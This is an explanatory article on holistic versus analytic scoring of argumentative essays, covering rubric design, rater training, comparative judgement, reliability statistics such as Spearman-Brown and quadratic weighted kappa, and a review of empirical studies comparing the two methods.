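# Holistic versus analytic scoring of argumentative essays

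## The two scoring methods and how each is carried out

An argumentative essay takes a position on a question and defends it with reasons. Schools, universities and testing organizations set these essays to find out how well people write and think, and there are two main ways to score them. In holistic scoring, a rater gives the essay one score for its overall quality. In analytic scoring, the rater gives it a separate score on each of several criteria, such as organization or strength of argument, and may then combine those scores into a total. With either method, raters usually work from a rubric, a written guide that names the criteria or the levels of quality and describes what earns each score. For most of the history of essay scoring, the raters were teachers and examiners, but today they are often language models. Developers who train other models on these scores must also choose between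 holistic and analytic scoring.

Most people call any single overall score holistic if it isn't calculated from scores for the parts, but some specialists define holistic scoring more narrowly. Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, an annotated bibliography of the early research, require the final score to come from two or more independent ratings. By their definition, a teacher who grades alone is practicing "connoisseurship", even if she carefully considers the essay as a whole.

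### One essay scored both ways

Suppose a teacher asks her students to argue for or against free city buses and to answer at least one objection. One of them hands in this:

> Cities should make their buses free. A fare is a larger sum to a cleaner than to an office worker, so it keeps out the people who have no other way to travel. Libraries are free for the same reason, and nobody thinks readers have stopped valuing books. Some people object that free buses would cost the city too much. But these people usually own cars and have never stood in the rain waiting for a bus they could barely afford. A city that cares about its poorest residents should scrap the fare.

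A holistic rater using a six-point scale reads the essay once and might give it a 4. The position is plain, the point about who finds the fare a burden is a real reason, and the prose is clean. The reply to the cost objection is bad because it attacks the people who raise the objection and doesn't address the cost. The 4 combines these judgments without showing how much each one counted. A second rater could notice the same things but give the essay a 3 because the bad reply bothers them more. By Haswell and Elliot's account, the psychologist Cyril Burt saw this problem in impression marking as early as 1936, when he held that a total impression results from distinguishable elements that readers may value very differently.

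An analytic rater might score an essay on four criteria, each on the same six-point scale, and give it 4 for its reasons, 2 for its reply to objections, 5 for organization and 6 for language. The plain average is 4.25. If the teacher counts reasons and replies double, the average becomes (8 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6, or about 3.8. With a pass mark of 4, the change in weights makes the essay fail even though the rater's four scores are the same.

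Both methods require weighing an essay's strengths against its weaknesses, such as a good reason against a bad reply to an objection. A holistic rater does this in her head for each essay, while analytic scoring uses a formula that the rubric's designer chose before seeing the essay.

### Why essay scoring needs a method

Good readers who grade as they please disagree a great deal. The best-known evidence is *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), an Educational Testing Service (ETS) study in which 53 readers graded 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades out of a possible nine, and 94% received at least seven.

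The median correlation between readers was .31. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that a straight line predicts one set exactly from the other, and 0 means that a straight line doesn't help predict it. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for, so at .31 one reader's grades account for only about a tenth of the variation in another's.

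That figure comes from uncontrolled grading, so it should not be quoted as the agreement to expect from trained raters. Diederich and colleagues wanted to find out how readers' opinions differ and why, so they did not try to make their readers grade alike. More than half of the variability in grades was random or peculiar to a single reader. In the rest, they found a substantial core of agreement on general merit and five additional "schools of thought".

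The team identified the schools through factor analysis, which searches a table of correlations for groups of scores that rise and fall together. Here, each group of scores came from readers with similar tastes. According to Haswell and Elliot, the team worked out what each group cared about from the comments readers had written on the papers, and named the five factors ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. Flavor is roughly the personality a reader senses in the prose. The largest school, with sixteen readers, put ideas first. The schools do not seem to have divided by profession, because readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

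People have drawn opposite lessons from this study. If readers disagree because they care about different things, it makes sense to name those things and have every reader score all of them, and the five factors did become the basis of a famous analytic scale. But Haswell and Elliot point to a table in the report's appendix showing that the factors were correlated, in a pattern that a single underlying factor could explain. They take this as statistical support for the holistic score, on the view that the schools of thought share one general sense of merit. Both lessons seem fair. The shared sense of merit exists, but one uninstructed reader's grade is a poor measure of it. The procedures below are the main ways examiners have tried to get better measurements from fallible readers.

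### Running a holistic session

The organizers first read a batch of the essays and pick out anchor papers, which are essays they agree are typical of each point on the scale. A rater who is unsure whether an essay is a 3 or a 4 can then compare it with the anchor papers for those scores. This is easier than applying a phrase like "adequate development" without examples.

Next, the raters train together by all scoring the same few papers, comparing their results and arguing about the differences. Paul Diederich, the lead researcher of the 1961 study, had run such sessions at the University of Chicago in the 1940s. He reported that marks came closer together after every reader had marked the same four or five papers, though discrepancies remained.

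Raters then read the essays quickly. In a 1950 trial at ETS, Ann Coward had raters judge the "total merit" of essays from the Foreign Service examination from 1 to 10 "boldly, decisively, and rapidly". White and Venneman's *NAEP Scoring of Twelfth-Grade Informative Writing* lists the instructions for a much larger operation, the 1998 writing test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a program that tests samples of American schoolchildren. Scorers were to read the whole response quickly and score their total impression. They were to be aware of mistakes without dwelling on each one, follow the scoring guide rather than their personal standards, and read "supportively rather than critically". The instructions also explain the theory behind the method, which is that the factors involved in writing are all related and none can be separated from the others.

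Stephen Wiseman, an English chief examiner, said in 1949 that when he marked school essays analytically, the obvious best essay often did not get the highest mark. He still thought analytic marking was better for teaching.

Organizers sometimes control the spread of scores too. Coward's holistic raters had to put at least one paper but no more than ten in each of the lowest and highest categories, and most of the others near the middle. With 100 candidates, a 10 therefore meant "among the best of this batch". Haswell and Elliot object that there was no evidence that the candidates' ability followed such a curve, and that Foreign Service applicants were probably a skilled group. Anchor papers from an earlier year make the meaning of a score more consistent across batches.

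At least one more rater then scores each essay without seeing the first score, and the organizers combine the scores in one of two ways. These are based on different ideas about what disagreement between raters is.

- In pooled-rater scoring, they average or sum the scores however far apart they are. The English county of Devon did this from 1940 in its examination for secondary-school places. Four teachers read each of some 2,500 essays quickly on a 13-point scale, and the result was the average. Each reader's private tastes partly cancel against the others'.
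- In adjusted-rater scoring, a large gap is a fault to repair. If the bus essay gets a 4 and a 3, the two scores stand. If it gets a 5 and a 2, a more experienced reader scores it again. At Chicago the two original readers reread the paper together, explained their marks and agreed on a compromise, which Diederich expected to be necessary for about one paper in ten or twelve.

Pooling needs more readers but less training. It also keeps information that adjustment discards, because a 5 to 2 split among good readers may mean that the paper itself is unusual.

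### Comparative judgement

Comparative judgement is a holistic method in which a rater picks the better of two essays instead of scoring each one on a scale. Several raters repeat this with different pairs, and a statistical model then calculates a score for every essay from all their choices.

The usual model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, assumes that each essay has a position on a single line of quality, and that the chance of its winning depends only on how far ahead it is:

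P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the positions of the two essays. If the positions are equal, each essay wins half the time. An essay with a lead of 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one with a lead of 2 wins about 88%. A computer searches for the set of positions that makes the raters' choices most probable. Two essays that were never compared with each other still get places on the same line, because comparisons with other essays link them.

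Comparative judgement is attractive because it removes the effect of a rater's harshness. A severe rater and a generous one might give the bus essay a 2 and a 5, but when either compares it with another essay, she can only say which is better. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, add that every essay gets a score and a standard error, an estimate of how uncertain the score is. They also note that raters can compare answers to quite different questions, which would be hard to cover with a single rubric. However, the positions mean nothing outside the batch until someone adds anchor papers or a pass mark, and a student learns only that her essay lost more comparisons than it won.

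Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalyzed 101 datasets and concluded that 10 comparisons per essay (or other piece of work) are generally enough, fewer than earlier advice recommended. They describe two ways researchers check the result. One is to split the raters into halves, build a scale from each half's judgements and correlate the two scales. The other is to calculate scale separation reliability, which compares the spread of the essays along the scale with the uncertainty in their positions. This method doesn't require splitting the raters, and Kinnear and colleagues found it a fair proxy for agreement between raters, provided that researchers require at least .8 instead of the customary .7.

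### Running an analytic session

In analytic scoring, the organizers do more of the work before the reading, starting with choosing the criteria. In a British trial of about 1934, Philip Hartog and Edmond Rhodes had teachers score ideas, vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, sentence structure, spelling and handwriting. Diederich started from the five factors his team had found in readers' judgments. In his 1966 scale for teachers, he split mechanics into parts, making eight criteria in all. Raters score each from 1 to 5, and ideas and organization count double in the version in his 1974 handbook, *Measuring Growth in English*.

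In *Paul B. Diederich?*, Haswell (2014) traces the ESL Composition Profile directly to this scale. Holly Jacobs and colleagues published the profile in 1981 for people writing in English as a second language. It has five criteria and a maximum of 100 points. The table lists roughly matching criteria side by side.

| Diederich's scale | Points | ESL Composition Profile | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
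| Ideas | 2–10 | Content | 13–30 |
| Organization | 2–10 | Organization | 7–20 |
| Wording | 1–5 | Vocabulary | 7–20 |
| Flavor | 1–5 | (no equivalent) | |
| Usage | 1–5 | Language use | 5–25 |
| Punctuation, spelling, handwriting | 1–5 each | Mechanics | 2–5 |
| Total | 10–50 | Total | 34–100 |

Neither scale has a separate line for the strength of an argument, so raters must score it under ideas or content. On Diederich's scale, the bus essay might get 3 for ideas and 4 for organization, which are doubled to 6 and 8, then 4 for wording, 3 for flavor, 5 each for usage, punctuation and spelling, and 4 for legible handwriting, for a total of 40 out of 50. A stricter rater who gave ideas a 2 because of the failed reply would lower the total by two points.

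The next step is to write the level descriptions. The Profile divides each criterion into four bands. For content, the top band (27 to 30) is for an essay that shows real knowledge of the subject and develops its thesis thoroughly. The next band (22 to 26) is for an essay that shows some knowledge but has limited development and lacks detail, and the bands continue down to 13. A rater finds the band that fits and then chooses a number within it. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, an article about preparing graduate teaching assistants, quotes a few of the Profile's descriptions and notes that they make up only 5 percent of what a rater has to know.

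The next step is to set the weights. In *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments*, the ETS handbook for its own staff, Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston (2005) say that there is no single accepted formula for doing this. Weights typically reflect what subject specialists think is important. Some test makers weight tasks by the time they take, and others by their consequences. In a test for health-care workers, for example, asking the patient's name could count heavily because confirming the patient's identity may be the most important step.

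A criterion's official weight can also differ from its actual influence on how essays rank. If nearly every essay gets the same content score, content hardly affects the ranking, whatever its official weight. In the Profile, for example, content has the largest maximum, 30 points against 25 for language use. But content scores cannot go below 13, so content can separate two essays by at most 17 points, while language use can separate them by 20. Dividing each intended weight by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread, corrects for this. Baldwin and colleagues describe this remedy for tasks, but it works for criteria too. If two criteria should count equally and one has scores that spread twice as widely, that criterion gets half the multiplier.

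The scoring itself is slower than in a holistic session, since the rater makes five or eight decisions about each essay. She should make each one separately. That is hard, because a strong impression of one quality tends to color the scores for the others, which researchers call the halo effect. Addition is the easy part, and after it the organizers still have to deal with raters who disagree. Tiwari (2023), in *Use Of Jacobs ESL Composition Profile to Evaluate University Students' Writing*, had two teachers in Nepal score 40 essays after two weeks of instruction, and called in a third when their totals were more than ten points apart. That happened with six essays. (His article prints the maximum for content as 35, evidently a slip, since the criteria would then add up to 105.)

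It is unclear whether the criteria suit the writers teachers now apply them to. Tiwari cites work by Ghanbari and colleagues, who could not establish where the Profile's five criteria came from. They suspected that the student essays behind it, by freshmen at Cornell, Middlebury and the University of Pennsylvania, included none by second-language writers. The composition scholar Bob Broad charged that the 1961 study behind Diederich's scale set out to simplify and standardize the evaluation of writing. Haswell once made similar complaints but came to think this unfair to Diederich, who had offered the scale as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers resolve their differences, not as a way to grade papers. Analytic scoring can still help raters do this. If two raters give the bus essay a 3 and a 5, they can go through the list of criteria to find out what they disagree about.

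### Methods between the two

Many scoring schemes mix the two methods, and Baldwin and colleagues warn their staff that a brief label such as "modified holistic" does not adequately identify a scoring process. It is more useful to ask what the rater records and who combines the judgments into a score.

In holistic scoring guided by listed criteria, which Haswell and Elliot call trait-informed scoring, the rater studies a short list of criteria, keeps them all in mind and then gives one score. The scoring remains holistic as long as the rater combines the criteria herself, and becomes analytic once she writes down a score for each criterion and adds the scores. The same rubric can be used for both methods. In *Writing evaluation*, Bacha (2001) used the ESL Composition Profile to score final-exam essays by Arabic-speaking students in Lebanon both holistically and analytically.

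The 1998 NAEP test used this guided kind of scoring, which its organizers called "focused holistic scoring". Raters gave each essay one score on six levels, using a detailed guide that directed their attention to organization, development, syntax and mechanics. The published samples, in which students argue for or against registering to vote, show the effect of that focus. One response, rated "Uneven", the third level from the bottom, directly answers a friend in the assignment who doubts that a single vote changes anything. It gives an example in which two unregistered friends could have turned a 50 to 49 defeat into a 51 to 50 win, but the spelling is poor and the points do not connect. Another response, rated "Excellent", opens by calling the question of whether one vote matters irrelevant, then includes an eloquent passage about the human power of thought. White and Venneman praise its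 consistent, elaborated argument and its command of rhetoric. It is far better written than the "Uneven" response, though arguably a weaker answer to the friend.

In primary-trait scoring, the rater gives one score, as in holistic scoring, but for how well the essay does the job the assignment set. For the bus essay, the trait might be whether the writer answers an objection. The essay would score low, perhaps a 2 out of 6, and its clean prose would not raise the score. The drawbacks are that each new assignment needs its own scoring guide and that the score leaves out the essay's other qualities.

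A yes/no checklist is closer to analytic scoring than to holistic scoring. It is an analytic rubric with only two levels for each criterion, and the score is the number of criteria met. For the bus essay, the list might run: states a position (yes), gives a reason (yes), mentions an objection (yes), answers it (no), for a score of three out of four. Even decisions that look this easy to agree on depend heavily on the wording. If the last item were "responds to an objection", the essay would score four out of four, since an insult is a response. Examiners can also use more than one method, as NAEP has done by using checks of this kind for content that is either present or absent, alongside holistic and primary-trait scores in the same program.

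### Agreement, reliability and validity

To judge whether any of these procedures worked, researchers usually begin by comparing two raters' scores for the same essays. Correlation is the simplest measure, and it has a blind spot. The two teachers in Tiwari's study had a correlation of .86, although one of them gave totals almost four points higher on average. Correlation looks only at whether scores rise and fall together, so a rater who is consistently generous loses nothing by it. (The .86 is also somewhat flattering, because for the six disputed essays the calculation used whichever two scores were closest.)

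Quadratic weighted kappa deals with the blind spot. It corrects for agreement that would occur by chance, and it punishes a large gap much more than a small one, because it squares the gaps. One way to write it is:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the raters) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

If one rater gives four essays the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a second gives them 1, 2, 4 and 3, the gaps are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the average squared gap is 0.5. The chance figure is the average squared gap across all sixteen pairings of a score from the first rater with a score from the second, which is 2.5. Kappa is 1 − 0.5/2.5, or .80. A kappa of 1 means identical scores, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The table compares the same first rater with three possible second raters.

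| Second rater's scores | Identical scores | Correlation | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2 of 4 | .80 | .80 |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | 2 of 4 | −.80 | −.80 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 | .71 |

The colleagues in the top two rows match the first rater equally often, but one of them has swapped the best essay with the worst. The colleague in the bottom row ranks the essays perfectly but scores each one a point too high, which lowers kappa but not correlation. The extra point is harmless if the aim is to pick out the best essay, but serious if there is a pass mark.

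Agreement between raters is one part of reliability, which is how far scores would stay the same with other raters, on other occasions or with other essay topics. Baldwin and colleagues stress that one part cannot substitute for another. Using more raters makes a score depend less on who the raters are, but making it depend less on the topic requires more essays. Ten readers can agree perfectly about one essay and still know little about how its writer would do next month. At Chicago in 1943, Diederich found that a quarter of the students got a different score on a second essay written three weeks after the first.

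Validity is distinct from agreement between raters and concerns how well the scores support the conclusions people draw from them. If a university takes a high score as a sign that a student can argue, it needs evidence that the score reflects the student's arguing, and agreement between raters does not show this. A program that scored essays by word count would give an essay the same score every time, but it would rank a long, bad argument above a short, good one.

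## Measuring reliability and comparing the two methods

If two raters score the same essays separately, the correlation between their scores estimates the reliability of one rater's scores. But examiners often report an average over several raters or a total over several criteria. That average or total is usually more reliable than the scores that go into it, and how much more depends on whether those scores share errors.

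### Averaging several readers

In 1910 the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula that predicts the reliability of an average:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two single readers, k is the number of readers, and R is the reliability of their average score. Among readers who graded as they pleased, Diederich and colleagues found a median correlation of .31. For five such readers the formula gives:

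R = (5 × .31) / (1 + 4 × .31) = 1.55 / 2.24 = .69

If a second group of five readers graded the same essays, the two groups' averages would correlate at about .69. The correlation would be about .80 with nine readers per group and .90 with twenty. The gains shrink quickly as readers are added. A second reader raises the reliability from .31 to .47, but a tenth adds less than .02.

The formula works because independent errors partly cancel when grades are averaged. With a correlation of .31, about 31% of the variance in one reader's grades reflects what the readers have in common, and the other 69% is error. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Averaging five readers' grades does not change the shared variance but divides the error variance by five, so the reliability is .31 / (.31 + .69/5), or .69, the same value the formula gives.

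Errors that all the readers share, such as overrating long essays, do not cancel, and the formula counts them as if they were quality.

### Separating writers, raters and tasks

The Spearman-Brown formula treats all the variance that the readers' scores don't share as a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides this error by source. In a full study, several raters score essays that the same students wrote on several tasks, and the researcher then estimates how much of the variance comes from each source.

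| Source of variance | Example |
|---|---|
| Writer (W) | Some students argue better than others |
| Rater (R) | One rater is harsh with everybody |
| Task (T) | Everybody finds the question about free buses hard |
| Writer and rater (WR) | One rater has a soft spot for a particular student's style |
| Writer and task (WT) | One student happens to know a lot about buses |
| Rater and task (RT) | One rater is harsh, but only on bus essays |
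| Everything else (E) | A rater is tired when she reaches a particular essay |

The generalizability coefficient compares the variance between writers with the errors that could change their ranking. With n raters and m tasks, it is:

G = W / (W + WR/n + WT/m + E/(n × m))

Adding raters shrinks WR, adding tasks shrinks WT, and adding either shrinks E. R, T and RT do not appear because, if every rater scores every essay, a harsh rater or a hard task lowers all the scores equally without changing the ranking. But they matter if there is a pass mark, so researchers then use the dependability coefficient, which adds R/n + T/m + RT/(n × m) to the denominator. Bang (2013), in *Reliability of National Writing Project's Analytic Writing Continuum Assessment System*, gives .80 as the threshold for a high generalizability coefficient.

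When each student writes only one essay, nobody can separate W from WT, because a high score could come from knowing a lot about buses or from arguing well. Most comparisons of holistic and analytic scoring use one essay per student. Their coefficients therefore measure how well raters agree about an essay, and may overstate how well its score would predict the student's score on the next essay. Coffman (1966), in *On the Validity of Essay Tests of Achievement*, estimates rater agreement and consistency across essays separately, as reading reliability and score reliability.

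The classic figures for reading reliability and score reliability come from *The Measurement of Writing Ability* (1966), a College Board study by Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman. They had 646 secondary-school students write on five topics, and five readers gave each essay a quick holistic score from 1 to 3. The sum of a student's 25 scores had a reading reliability of .921 and a score reliability of .841. The ranking of students would therefore have changed little if new readers had scored the same essays, and somewhat more if the students had also written on new topics.

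We can use those two figures to estimate the reliability that other numbers of essays and readers would have given. If the variance of the students' average scores is set at 1, differences between writers account for .841. Variation in each writer's performance from topic to topic accounts for .921 − .841 = .080 after averaging over five topics, or .40 for a single topic. The remaining .079 is reader error after averaging over 25 readings, or about 1.98 for a single reading. The reliability for m essays with n different readers each is therefore .841 / (.841 + .40/m + 1.98/(n × m)).

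| Readers per essay | One essay | Two essays | Five essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .26 | .41 | .64 |
| 2 | .38 | .55 | .75 |
| 5 | .51 | .68 | .84 |

Five readings of one essay give a reliability of .51, while one reading each of five essays gives .64 with the same number of readings. Even an unlimited number of readers could not raise the reliability of a single essay above .68, which is no better than two essays with five readers each. The exact figures apply only to these students and this three-point scale, but any test that relies on one essay has a limit on its reliability that adding readers cannot raise.

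### Why five criteria are not worth five readers

It is a mistake to use k = 5 in the Spearman-Brown formula for one analytic rater who scores five criteria. All five scores come from the same person reading the same essay, so the halo effect can carry one misjudgment into all of them.

Suppose the true differences between essays have a variance of 1. Each reader's overall impression of an essay contains an error with a variance of 0.5, which goes into every score she gives that essay. Each score also has a separate error, with a variance of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all five criteria measure the same underlying quality.

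| Arrangement | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, one score | 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1) | .40 |
| One reader, five criteria | 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1/5) | .59 |
| Two readers, one score each | 1 / (1 + 0.5/2 + 1/2) | .57 |
| Five readers, one score each | 1 / (1 + 0.5/5 + 1/5) | .77 |

Scoring more criteria averages out only the separate errors. The error in the reader's impression stays at 0.5, so even a hundred criteria would not raise her reliability above .67. Adding readers averages out both kinds of error, and in this example a second reader raises reliability almost as much as four extra criteria.

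The mistaken calculation gives a much higher figure. The correlation between any two of this reader's criterion scores is 1.5/2.5, or .60, because they share both the true quality and her error of impression. Putting .60 into the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 5 gives .88. This is a measure of internal consistency, which is how closely the criterion scores correlate with one another. A second reader's total would correlate with hers at only .59. A high reliability reported for an analytic rubric may therefore show only that each rater's own scores were consistent across the criteria.

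### Argumentative essays scored both ways

In *Examining the Impact of Scoring Methods on the Institutional EFL Writing Assessment*, Han and Huang (2017) had ten raters at a Turkish university score 36 argumentative essays written in English. The raters scored them holistically first and analytically three weeks later, without knowing that they were the same essays. Both scales had ten points and covered grammar, content, organization, style and mechanics. The dependability of a single rater's scores was .43 with holistic scoring and .41 with analytic scoring. With all ten raters, it was .88 and .87. Either method would need six raters to reach .80.

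The two methods were nearly tied in reliability, but their errors differed. The variance in rater severity was about twice as large in holistic scoring (.67) as in analytic scoring (.32). However, analytic scoring separated the essays a little less and had slightly more of the error that changes their order. If the essays only need to be ranked, severity doesn't matter, and the reliability of a single rater is about .52 for holistic scoring and .45 for analytic scoring. Analytic scoring compares better when there is a pass mark, because severity then matters, but here it only about matched holistic scoring.

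The two methods also ranked the essays in nearly the same order. Han and Huang's variances imply that, with enough raters to remove the error, holistic and analytic scores would correlate at about .98. This is a little surprising, since the analytic scale gave grammar 30% of the weight and content 20%, while three of the four raters they interviewed said content mattered most in their holistic scoring. Perhaps the students who wrote good English also tended to have better content.

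Some features of the study limit what it can show. Instructors deliberately picked strong, middling and weak essays, which makes any method look more reliable. Eight of the ten raters already used holistic scoring often, and training lasted only about 25 minutes per method.

The gap is much larger in *Assessing the Quality of Argumentative Texts* (2022), which compared the two methods using 130 essays by Flemish students aged about 17. The students argued about keeping zoos or lowering the voting age to 16. A researcher and a language teacher both scored 31 of the essays. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the essays rather than disagreement between the raters, was .48 for their holistic scores and .98 for their analytic totals.

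A figure of .98 is unusually high for essay scoring, and the rubric probably explains most of it. The rubric gives points for the parts of an argument, such as a claim, a counterclaim and a rebuttal, and for the evidence for each. Three of its six items measure only whether a part is present. Two raters could easily agree that the bus essay mentions a counterclaim and still disagree about how good the essay is. The researcher had also spent three to four hours training the teacher, which included teaching this model of argument in detail. For holistic scoring, the pair had only a scale from 0 to 10 and their general impressions. The study therefore compared a structural checklist with unguided impression marking, and we can't tell from it how well a good holistic rubric would have done.

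In a comparative judgement of the same essays, 132 university students each judged 20 pairs, and the resulting scale had a reliability of .83. That figure is for many people's combined judgements, whereas the .48 is for a single holistic rater, so the difference doesn't show that comparing essays is far more reliable than scoring them. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average score from five holistic raters would have a reliability of .82.

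### Comparisons on other writing

*A Study on Rater Reliability Under Holistic and Analytic Scoring*, by Lin and Xiao, used the largest set of essays that every rater scored both ways. Fifteen raters, nearly all postgraduates in language testing, scored 300 essays from a Chinese university's College English Placement Test. With a single rater, the generalizability coefficient was .80 for holistic scoring and .82 for analytic scoring, and Lin and Xiao conclude that one rater is enough.

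That conclusion is too generous. Lin and Xiao had picked 30 essays from each of ten levels of ability, so the sample probably contained more very good and very bad essays than an ordinary intake, which are easy to tell apart. If the variance between essays were half as large and the raters made the same errors, the holistic coefficient would fall from .80 to about .67. The difference between the methods is also less clear than it looks from the coefficients. When they checked how predictably each rater used the scales, one of the fifteen fell outside their acceptable range in holistic scoring and five did in analytic scoring. Three of the five were erratic, and the other two bunched their scores near the middle.

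In Lin and Xiao's combined analysis, 62.6% of the variance came from essays doing better under one method than the other, which implies that the two methods' scores correlate at only about .19. This is hard to believe, because Lin and Xiao made the analytic scale by splitting up the holistic one. A mistake in matching the two sets of scores seems likelier than the methods measuring two nearly unrelated kinds of quality. Such a mistake would not affect the separate coefficients of .80 and .82.

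The best-trained raters were in a German study, Schipolowski and Böhme's (2016) *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education*, which used short persuasive and informative texts by 1,365 eighth-graders. One group of seven raters gave holistic scores on a five-level scale adapted from NAEP's, and another group of seven judged 14 yes/no criteria. Each rater had about 80 hours of training in their method. The typical intraclass correlation was .69 for the holistic score and .73 for the total of the 14 criteria.

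Agreement on single criteria was much lower, with a median kappa of .46. Quadratic weighting makes no difference to kappa when there are only two possible scores. If the criteria had all measured the same thing with independent errors, the Spearman-Brown formula would predict a reliability of .92 for the total of 14. The actual figure of .73 is well short of this, probably both because each rater's errors were correlated across criteria and because the criteria measured different things. The .46, rather than the .73, is the relevant figure for reporting or rewarding criteria one at a time.

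Some of the persuasive tasks had a criterion for whether the student explicitly anticipated a counterargument. Schipolowski and Böhme had to drop the category containing this criterion from their further analyses of persuasive writing because the scores were so lopsided that the raters' agreement meant little. An important part of argument can be hard to score reliably simply because few students attempt it. For example, if two raters each find a counterargument in 5 essays out of 100 but agree on only 2 of them, they agree on 94 essays overall, mostly because the counterargument is plainly missing, but their kappa is only .37.

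The result that most favors holistic scoring comes from untrained teachers. Çetin (2011), in *Reliability of Raters for Writing Assessment*, divided 344 essays among 31 raters in Istanbul, most of them new to teaching. Scores correlated at .78 for pairs of holistic raters, .68 for pairs of analytic raters, and .60 for pairs with one of each. The holistic raters had no written rubric, so the result is evidence against the assumption that a rubric automatically improves agreement. But the holistic pairs scored only 64 essays and the analytic pairs a different 138. With samples this small, a gap of this size would occur by chance about one time in five even if the methods were equally reliable. The low correlation for mixed pairs is a practical reason not to let each rater choose a method.

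*An investigation into rater performance with a holistic scale* (Park and Yan, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion with experienced raters. Nine certified raters on an American placement test agreed rather poorly when they scored 152 essays holistically. They agreed much better, and were more consistent, with a yes/no analytic scale that the researchers had developed from the holistic one. Based on interviews and recordings of the raters thinking aloud, Park and Yan suggest that the yes/no questions helped by breaking a complicated judgment into smaller ones.

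Reliability also includes whether a rater gives the same essay a similar score later. In *Measuring Essay Assessment*, Kayapınar (2014) had ten raters score 44 essays twice by general impression, twice with a checklist and twice with an analytic scale, with ten weeks between sessions. The median correlation between a rater's first and second scores was .49 for general impression, .85 for the checklist and .72 for the scale. Consistency varied more between raters than between methods. With each method, one rater's two sets of scores were almost unrelated (correlations of .04, .07 and .02), while the most consistent rater reached .88 or higher. The German raters show the reverse pattern, with about .84 for scores on the whole text and .71 for the yes/no criteria. But their holistic scale included described levels and sample essays, while Kayapınar's raters had no guidance for general impression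 marking.

### A different meaning of "analytic"

Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, report one of the larger advantages for an analytic approach. They randomly assigned 24 Swedish teachers to an analytic or a holistic grading model. Pairs of teachers gave exactly the same grade 66% of the time with the analytic model and 46% with the holistic one. Ordinary kappa, which treats all disagreements as equally bad, was .60 for the analytic model and .41 for the holistic one.

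However, nobody in this study scored criteria separately. Four 12-year-olds had each completed four writing assignments, only one of them argumentative. Teachers using the analytic model graded each assignment during the semester and then used those grades to decide a final grade. Teachers using the holistic model saw all four assignments at once and gave one grade. The study therefore compares ways of combining several pieces of work. It is not evidence that five criterion scores for one essay are more reliable than an overall score.

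Even for the question the study addressed, the evidence is limited. The teachers graded only four students, and both groups ranked them almost identically, with average rank correlations of .97 and .94. Their disagreements were mostly about which grade a given level of work deserved. The analytic group had also spent a semester with the material, so familiarity may have helped them.

### Why the results conflict

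Five of the comparisons report a figure for single raters under both methods.

| Study | Training | Holistic raters' written guide | Holistic | Analytic total | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Huang | 25 minutes per method | Same five criteria | .43 | .41 | Dependability |
| Lin and Xiao | Practice on 10 essays | Same five criteria | .80 | .82 | Generalizability |
| Schipolowski and Böhme | 80 hours per method | Described levels, sample essays | .69 | .73 | Intraclass correlation |
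| Çetin | None | None | .78 | .68 | Rank correlation |
| *Assessing the Quality of Argumentative Texts* | 3–4 hours | None | .48 | .98 | Intraclass correlation |

Where the holistic raters had a proper written guide, the two methods came within .04 of each other. The big gaps appear where they had none, and go in opposite directions. This suggests that guidance matters more than whether the rater gives one score or several. Park and Yan's raters are an exception, since they had a holistic scale and still did better with yes/no questions. Five studies are also too few to settle the question, especially since they differ in so many other ways.

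Training alone does not explain the pattern, since Çetin's untrained raters had higher figures than Han and Huang's raters, who had some training. The two studies also used a different mix of essays and a different measure of reliability, so readers can compare the methods within each row but should not compare one row with another.

The order of scoring is another problem. Han and Huang, Lin and Xiao, and the Flemish raters all scored holistically first. By the time they scored analytically, they had more practice and had already read the essays, which could have helped analytic scoring. They may also have been more tired or bored, which could have hurt it. A better design would have half the raters start with each method. Schipolowski and Böhme avoided most of the problem by using a separate group of raters for each method, though two people served in both.

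Scale length also affects the results, especially when researchers count exact agreement. Five criteria on a six-point scale can produce 26 different totals, while a holistic score on the same scale has six possible values. Two analytic raters who agree on nearly everything can easily differ by a point on the total. Researchers therefore often count scores one point apart as agreement, but this is very lenient on a short scale. Schipolowski and Böhme's holistic raters gave identical scores 57% of the time and scores within one level 97% of the time, but the intraclass correlation for the same scores was .69.

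Bang uses the lenient count for a six-point system with one holistic score and six criterion scores, and reports agreement of 89% to 93% on more than 9,000 papers. Two raters would be within one point of each other 82% of the time if they assigned scores at random, each giving 40% of papers a 3, 40% a 4, 10% a 2 and 10% a 5. The lenient count can also hide a difference between methods. When Jönsson and Balan counted neighboring grades as agreement, the 20-point advantage of their analytic model shrank to four points, 94% against 90%.

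### The cost in rater time

All four raters whom Han and Huang interviewed complained about how long analytic scoring took, and one said that scoring became very difficult with more than fifty papers. Lin and Xiao's raters took a day and a half to score 300 essays holistically and eight and a half days to score them analytically.

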